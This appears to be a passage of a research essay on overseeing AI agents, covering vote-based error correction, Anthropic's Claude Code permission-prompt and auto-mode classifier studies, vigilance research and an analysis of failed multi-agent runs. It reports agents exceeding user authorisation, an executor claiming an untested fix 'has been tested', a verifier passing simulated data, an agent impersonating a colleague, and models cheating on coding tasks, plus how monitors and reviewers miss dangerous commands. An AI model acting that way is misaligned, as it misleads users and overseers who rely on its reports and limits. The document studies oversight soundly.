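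Step 10,241 in that run came closer to failing and took 18 votes, more than any other step. The second peg held only disk 13, and the third held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies mistook disk 14 for the top of its stack and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies put disk 13 in different places in the list of positions, which split the votes for the same wrong move between two answers. Exact matching therefore helped the right answer, partly by luck.

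Voting can still work when voters' errors share a cause. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the shared cause as a hidden switch that changes every voter's error rate at once, after which the voters err independently at the new rate. If the switch raises the error rate to 40%, the wrong answer has only about a 0.03% chance of winning when the required lead is k = 20. If it raises the rate to 60%, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and only 2% at k = 10, so requiring a bigger lead makes the vote less accurate. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general result for majority votes, which is that shared causes put a floor under the error rate exactly when they can make voters less accurate than chance.

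Researchers often summarise dependence between voters with an average correlation ρ, which turns N votes into an effective number of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes. For long runs, this effective number of votes can be far too reassuring. If voters err independently on 1% of steps and all together on one step in 100,000, the correlation is only about 0.001 and eight votes are still worth 7.9 independent ones, yet a million-step run will almost certainly fail. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies language models as judges, also cautions that its own effective number of judges does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

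Shared mistakes are common outside puzzles. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models emulated individual voters, and for more than 99% of voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs. Using five runs instead of one didn't measurably help the worst-represented group. Different models can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

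MAKER defended against this problem by discarding malformed replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but strict filtering clearly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, and without the filter there were many more. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that a similar approach, giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, didn't work.

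### A puzzle where the vote fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested MAKER's voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n checkers, one red and one blue, must swap places along a single row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 12 checkers a side need only 168. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy and made one move per call.

With a required lead of three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side but only 16% with 12. Its error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few, often because it dropped one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found that failures on a version of that puzzle fit an accumulation of small random errors. MAKER's million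 steps were therefore an unusually favourable case. The same voting rule can fail on a task 6,000 times shorter if the model is usually wrong on one of the moves.

Their remedy, LEAD, first collects several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. Starting earlier can help because the model may get a move wrong when it comes first in a reply but right when it comes second. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 checkers a side and 76% with 13.

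LEAD used over four times as many tokens as plain voting at 12 checkers, and it still detects a hard move only when predictions disagree. With GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side, the first predictions agreed on a wrong move so often that the method would almost never have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé needed 70 predictions per move to find any disagreement, which raised the success rate to 80% but used about 21 times as many tokens as plain voting.

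They also found that different models mostly struggle with different moves, so a mixed group of voters might do better on this puzzle. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* supports this idea, since the most accurate votes it measured combined frontier models with open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). The Colombian law results suggest that mixing models won't help when they all tend to give the same wrong answer.

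### How far real agent work fits

Unlike later review, voting finishes before a step takes effect, so it can catch errors in steps that can't be rolled back. A company could reserve voting for those steps and avoid paying for at least three calls on every harmless one. But the steps would have to resemble MAKER's in other ways for voting to work.

The steps have to be small, because a reply that contains 1,000 moves is almost never entirely right, even if the model is 99% accurate on each move. The replies also have to be comparable. Two correct database scripts rarely match character for character, so exact matching would split the votes for correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers are equivalent, but a mistake by that model could affect every vote on the step.

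MAKER was also given a known plan. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as a next aim. In a preliminary extension, GPT-4.1 mini broke multiplication problems into parts itself and voted on how to divide them. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This reduces the need to supply a plan, but multiplication still has one right answer that is easy to recognise.

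In software, the hardest condition to meet is that the voters can work out the right answer from what they are shown. In the database migration, every voter would see the same two similar column names, and most might make the same mistake of swapping the e-mail addresses. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder had the same problem, because a hundred votes on its next command would have started from the same blank output. Human reviewers who read the same screen one after another can also share a mistake.

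A check that uses other information can help more than further votes. Aksu shows that if a check's mistakes are independent of the model's, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right. The multiplier is the chance that the check accepts a right answer divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A test that accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 99, as much as raising k by one when p = 0.99. Such a test can also help on a step where all the voters agree on the wrong answer, where another vote would not. In the migration, comparing ten customers with the old table would be a test of this kind.

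## How well people judge permission prompts in Claude Code

So far, the overseer's miss rate m has been assumed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a measured miss rate for Claude Code, its coding agent, along with figures on how often users refuse the agent's requests in ordinary work.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code edits a software project's files and runs shell commands. In manual mode, it shows the user a command or edit and waits for permission before carrying it out. It needs no permission to read or search files. Users who are tired of the prompts can write an allow rule, which approves a class of commands in advance, or switch the prompts off.

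According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate means many people approve commands by reflex.

Neither figure measures how often users approve something they should have rejected. If one command in 1,000 is bad, an overseer who makes no mistakes approves 99.9% of commands. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that runs a test.

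Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to read every command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. When a step produces no prompt, the user has no chance to reject it, so the miss rate is 100%.

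### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

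Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a language model classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The next table shows how their decisions overlapped. Anthropic gives the totals blocked and the two cells where the decisions differed, and the other values come from subtraction.

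| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person adds very little as a second check here.

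The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### How much the study proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in this result. Its post doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

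The testers were also not working on their own code. Someone who deletes a folder in a vendor's test environment loses nothing, so a tester might understand a command and approve it anyway, which would not be an approval error. But even if half of the 910 approvals were deliberate in this way, the testers would still have missed 455 of the remaining 598 commands, or 76%. In one respect, though, the study may overstate how well people judge prompts, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a subtle mistake in a long script.

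The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall miss rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group that had already seen 50. The share of dangerous commands blocked would then fall even if nobody became less attentive.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and Anthropic describes three points on the scale.

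| Score | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Damage to a production system, one in live use | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible and company-wide | Leaking a company's entire source code |

A second score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

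These people were doing their own work, so one objection to the tester study doesn't apply here. But flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode has 63 sessions with serious harm, and the pipeline flags all of them along with many harmless ones. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

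Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so manual sessions may involve more systems where a mistake would score 7. But in auto mode the agent can work longer without interruption, so it has more opportunities to do harm in a session. The comparison agrees with the tester study but can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

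### What the classifier misses

An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the classifier and its error rates. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier unless a narrower rule allows them.

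The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about anything the first flagged and can still allow it. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of *overeager* behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
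|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may be higher than the 11% in the tester study because overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving, while the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also improved the classifier between the two posts.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

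The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action, but it removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic later began showing the classifier the current state of the project's files before commands that could discard unsaved work.

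### One bad command in a thousand

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. How serious that is depends on how many commands the agent runs.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is bad and misses are independent. The entry rate q = e × m is then 0.001 times the miss rate, and the chance that at least one bad command gets through N prompts is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

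| Reviewer | Miss rate | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 39% | 99% |
| The testers | 86.4% | 35% | 99% |
| Classifier, at its rate on overeager actions | 17% | 8% | 57% |
| Classifier, at its rate on planted commands | 11% | 5% | 42% |

In a run of 500 prompts, the testers' review lowers the risk of a bad command getting through from 39% to only 35%, while the classifier lowers it to about 5%. The classifier's miss rate is about an eighth of the testers', so if an agent takes eight times as many steps in auto mode, about as many bad commands get through as before. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly because it allows runs of several hours, so longer runs may offset some of the added safety.

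False alarms do much less harm. The classifier would block two harmless actions in 500 at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Willison wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims, especially about deliberate attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm. In the three-state chain, restricting access lowers both the number of dangerous commands and the irreversibility rate b, so it helps even when the reviewer misses a dangerous command.

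### Rare targets and long watches

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

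Mackworth's signals disappeared if the watcher missed them, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where a doctor can look at an image for as long as necessary. The research on rare targets is therefore a closer match for permission prompts.

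Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Training doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal screening. Anthropic planted its commands in a similar way but didn't test a condition in which dangerous commands were common, so its study can't show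 how many of the misses were due to rarity.

People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The illustration's rate of one bad command in 1,000, or 0.1%, falls in that lowest range.

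An overseer may miss more bad commands because she becomes less able to tell them from good ones (a loss of *sensitivity*), because she requires stronger evidence before she refuses (a shift in her *criterion*), or because she stops reading the prompts. *The vigilance decrement* finds that the criterion often shifts over time, while researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity falls.

One explanation for the shift is that people report targets less often when targets appear less often. An overseer who expects one bad command in 20 and sees none in the first 50 will refuse fewer of the next 50, even if she isn't tired. This could account for the testers' decline. Checking this would require knowing how often they refused harmless commands, since a shift in criterion should make those refusals rarer too.

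*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often answer too quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of their misses if they can correct their last answer. A similar remedy for agents might be a short delay between approval and execution, with a button to cancel.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried several ways to reduce misses, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also made people report more targets that weren't there. A company could copy this method by occasionally showing users fake dangerous commands and telling them at once if they approve one. More false refusals would be tolerable when the agent only has to try again after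 each one.

### Mistakes that don't look dangerous

The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The script that swapped two e-mail addresses in the database migration was none of these when the employee approved it, so the 89% in the tester study is weak evidence about errors of this kind.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find faults in code written by an agent. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct on two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail on two, and had a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks didn't reveal, on the other two. They had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

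The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

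In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance above zero, but the participants had to think of that test themselves.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people were in the second group. The pattern would fit a criterion that shifts with recent experience.

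Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the last three. They checked about equally often in both rounds but chose more useful checks in the second. Feedback may have helped, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, although practice could also explain the improvement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

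The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were also reviewing a finished function, and they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A user who answers hundreds of permission prompts a day can't spend that long on each one.

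### Fewer and larger approvals

A company could instead ask the overseer to approve larger pieces of work. Ten seconds on each of 500 prompts adds up to 83 minutes. In that time, she could do ten reviews, one every 50 steps, and spend about eight minutes on each. She would see what the steps had produced together and could run tests on it.

The drawback is that an error now waits about 25 steps on average for its first review, and it may become permanent in the meantime. The next table assumes that each review finds 39% of the errors that are still repairable, as in the study of silent defects, and that later reviews never find an error that an earlier one missed. The share still repairable comes from the earlier formula for periodic review.

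| Irreversibility rate per step (b) | Errors still repairable at the review | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 38% |

The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at b = 0.05 the ten reviews correct about the same share of errors. At b = 0.001, they correct almost three times that share. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of mistake, but larger approvals work best when the agent's steps are easy to undo.

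Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before someone intervened. With a review every ten steps, most errors are still repairable even at b = 0.05, but a 500-step run then needs 50 reviews, with less than two minutes for each if the total time stays the same.

Later review can't restore the only copy of a deleted file, so it works well to have a classifier block irreversible commands before they run and have people review larger pieces of reversible work. Anthropic warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The tester study makes it doubtful that a stream of permission prompts produces careful review either, so a company would have to set aside time for careful review before the few steps that can't be undone.

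Reviewing a plan avoids the delay, because the overseer can reject it before the agent acts. But she can only catch mistakes that appear in the plan. In the migration, the plan would have been to copy both e-mail addresses to the new table, and she would have been right to approve it.

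## What later review missed in 95 failed agent runs

Someone who reviews work later has an advantage over someone who answers permission prompts, because the run has continued and its results may contradict an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues, whose appendix contains the three-state chain, looked for such contradictions in 95 failed runs and checked whether any agent had used them.

### Tracing a failure back to its origin

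The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles share a task and send each other messages. Of the 95 runs, 88 belong to Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions from two tests for AI assistants. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code, produced 29 of these. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question, produced the other 59.

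For each run, an annotator read the whole log and looked for the *origin*, the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. It then recorded whether anything in the log contradicted the fault before the failure, whether anyone flagged a problem, how the agents responded, and whether the response removed the faulty state. The annotator had to cite a place in the log for each recorded step so that a reader could check it.

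In the Who&When runs, the fault began at a median of 18% of the way through. The run then continued for a median of 5.5 steps, and in one case 126, before it ended or gave its wrong answer. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected what the agents believed or planned, such as a list of facts or an idea of what a web page showed. In 40 runs, the fault began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25 it began when an agent made something up. Sometimes an agent gave a tool placeholder text instead of a real access key, and the tool then reported success. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager passed its team a garbled or different task, so the agents working on the answer never saw the original question.

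Who&When also has human labels for the *decisive* step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The error's origin was this step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11. When the origin was earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. A reviewer who examines only the decisive step may correct it and leave the assumption in place.

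### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs (88% of those with evidence), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of these, the agent never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 it acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

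An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). In 14 more, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify". The agents responded in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it.

Magentic-One shows that detecting a problem doesn't always lead to fixing it. Its orchestrator keeps a record of progress and often detected that the agents were stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. For example, an orchestrator that wrongly assumes a document is on a certain website may detect the repeated searches but order a different search of the same site.

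Going back to an earlier state often wouldn't have helped either. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it unless that was changed too. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

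### An example reported as a test

Wang and colleagues describe one run in detail, separately from their statistics. It used HyperAgent, a system in which a planner instructs agents that search, edit and run code. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. The bug was that moving a two-handled slider stopped the user from operating other controls in the same window.

The run had seven rounds of planning and six handoffs. After the planner settled on a change, it asked the executor, the agent that runs code, to test it. The executor wrote and ran a script that opened a chart window. Nobody was there to move the slider, so the only output was a message about fonts. That message showed that the script had started, but not whether the other controls now worked.

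The executor noted that someone had to operate the chart by hand, but its report listed the steps a user would take and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The report's last line was "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked the executor for running the test, stated that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

The executor's report mixed one real observation with an imagined result. It disclosed this weakness, but the planner kept the conclusion and dropped the warning. A second planner reading the same report could easily have done the same. Wang and colleagues propose tying every claim that something was tested to a record of what ran, which the planner reads for itself. In this run, the system would not have ended the task without a record showing that the controls responded.

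### What a sample of failures can show

The study's design almost guaranteed the finding that no response removed the faulty state, so the finding is not strong evidence against later review. The annotator looked for a fault that reached the final failure, which excluded any fault that had been fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors. In most of the 11 runs where the origin came after the human-labelled step, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different error caused the failure. The study therefore can't provide an estimate of the recovery rate r.

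The figures on unused evidence are more informative, but they also lack a comparison with successful runs. Zhao and colleagues' coding agents responded to signs of error much more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so agents in general probably use evidence more often than these 95 runs suggest.

The annotator was also a language model, with a separate instance of Claude reading each run. No person annotated a subset for comparison, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records. Claude could also read each log to the end before deciding what counted as evidence, and a contradiction is easier to spot when you know how the run turned out. An overseer during the run would have to distinguish it from signs that looked just as worrying but meant nothing, and the study doesn't count those signs.

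A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and the agents had no further chance to correct their mistakes. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, because the labels have a field for the responsible agent but none for a fault in the surrounding program.

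No people took part in any of the runs, so the study covers agents reviewing agents and doesn't measure how well a person would have done. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system.

Wang and colleagues describe another run that shows what this leaves out. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, then sent a message beginning "Hi Alex" to a different colleague. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but two accounts in the company directory would still have been named Alex Turner.

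### When a second look repeats the first mistake

In 44 of the 95 runs, some agent checked the work and wrongly passed it. Safety engineers studied the same problem in nuclear power plants, where one operator's work often gets a second check. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980 draft) gives the example of two valves that an operator has to reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets each valve 1% of the time. If the two omissions were independent, both valves would stay closed once in 10,000 times. But if the valves are side by side and an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, both stay closed once in 100 times.

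The final handbook of 1983 has formulas for cases between these extremes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate them and combine them into one. Let k be the chance that the second check fails on its own, and let a be a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it depends on the first. If the first check has failed, the second fails with probability

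a + (1 − a)k

One way to read this is that the second reviewer repeats the first one's failure in a fraction *a* of cases and otherwise judges independently. The second reviewer then catches only 1 − *a* times as many of the first one's misses as an independent reviewer would. The handbook sets *a* at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The next table applies these weights to a second reviewer who misses 10% of errors when judging independently, and to one who misses 1%. The last column assumes that both reviewers miss 10% when judging independently.

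| Dependence | Weight (a) | Second miss after a first, k = 10% | Second miss after a first, k = 1% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 15% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

With moderate dependence, a second reviewer who becomes ten times more careful lowers her miss rate on these errors from 23% to 15%. Making her independent lowers it to 10% with no extra care. Adding more reviewers also helps little if each depends highly on the one before. Five such reviewers together miss 0.9% of errors, about the same as two independent ones.

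Dependence between checks also makes errors last longer. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician tests a backup generator every Monday and sometimes forgets to put it back online. An inspector checks immediately afterwards. If the inspector misses the mistake and nobody looks again, the generator stays offline for 168 hours. A further check after 96 hours that misses 5% of mistakes cuts the average outage to about 100 hours. The draft's formula gives 104 because it overcounts the longer outages. If the later check is highly dependent on the inspector's, it misses 52.5% of mistakes and the average outage rises to about 134 hours.

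Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. They estimated the weight *a* from students operating a simplified reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two cases where both actions failed. A pair with no such cases would have had an estimate of zero, but the list includes none, so it may exaggerate typical dependence. The pairs were also successive actions by one person, which is different from one person reviewing another's work.

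In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the testers caught the classifier's misses only 38% as often as they would have if the two had made errors independently. That puts a at roughly 0.62, above the handbook's value for high dependence. Because the testers caught only six of those misses, the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. A person and a program can apparently miss many of the same commands even though they work very differently, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both.

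### Ten papers that share an assumption

Correlated mistakes can also mislead someone who combines many pieces of work, even when each piece has passed review. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses this problem for a company that uses AI agents to research whether its next AI system is safe. The company wants to know the probability that this system is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The research agents are not scheming, so any errors in their work are unintended.

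In one example, the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is safe. All ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Each paper may be correct given its assumptions, but if the theory is wrong, all ten lose their value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company initially sees a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the system passes 90% of the time if it isn't scheming and 30% if it is. Ten independent passes would cut the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system also passes each test 90% of the time. After ten passes, the probability of scheming would be about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

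The same mistake can happen in ordinary agent work. A company could run ten tests on its migrated customer table and count ten passes as strong evidence, even though every test looks up addresses through the faulty mapping.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch than human ones, and some of them apply to honest mistakes. Agents with the same training may share the same blind spots, and they may produce more work than people can review carefully. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested.

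Their separate argument, from *optimisation pressure*, is that training on human approval rewards an agent for work that looks correct, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Suppose an untrained agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and its reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. They let 20 errors through. If training halves the total to 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, the same reviewers let 25 through.

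Nobody in this example intends to deceive the reviewers, but training has selected for errors that they miss. The 20% miss rate measured on the old errors would badly understate the new rate of 50%, and arithmetic that assumes honest mistakes no longer applies. Much of the evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models also isn't about honest error. For example, one model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Their paper gives good reason to expect correlated honest errors, but it has no measurements of its own and doesn't show how common they are.

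They also explain why waiting for later research to expose the errors may not work in AI safety. In physics, people can usually test a wrong idea and discard it, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

### What a later review has to add

The 44 runs in which a check wrongly passed the work began with five kinds of fault: 16 wrong decisions, 16 invented facts, 6 garbled handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. Telling the checker to be more careful would not always have been enough, because it needed the source to catch an invented fact and the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

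Wang and colleagues had the annotator judge which kinds of control would have detected the fault and been able to act on it. The next table lists five of these kinds, and a run can count towards more than one.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| A statement of the task fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
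| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

These are judgments based on reading logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The 74% figure also adds little to the finding that 72% of runs contained unused evidence, because both come from the same annotator reading the same logs.

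Experiments that Wang and colleagues cite give better support for fresh evidence. In one, researchers corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while teams in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3%, because the right information could reach the flat teams by another path. Another study, by Luca Zanolini, compared rules for combining the decisions of several programs that approve payments. A rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. That study involved attempts to fool the programs, so the figures may differ for honest mistakes.

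A fixed statement of the task protects against a different fault, in which the manager garbles the task. The statement records the intended result, the limits on what the agent may do and the evidence that would show success, and it stays the same when the plan changes. In the ten runs where the manager garbled the task, a reviewer who saw only the manager's version could have approved a correct answer to the wrong question. The statement doesn't help if the user's request was itself defective, as it was in four of the runs.

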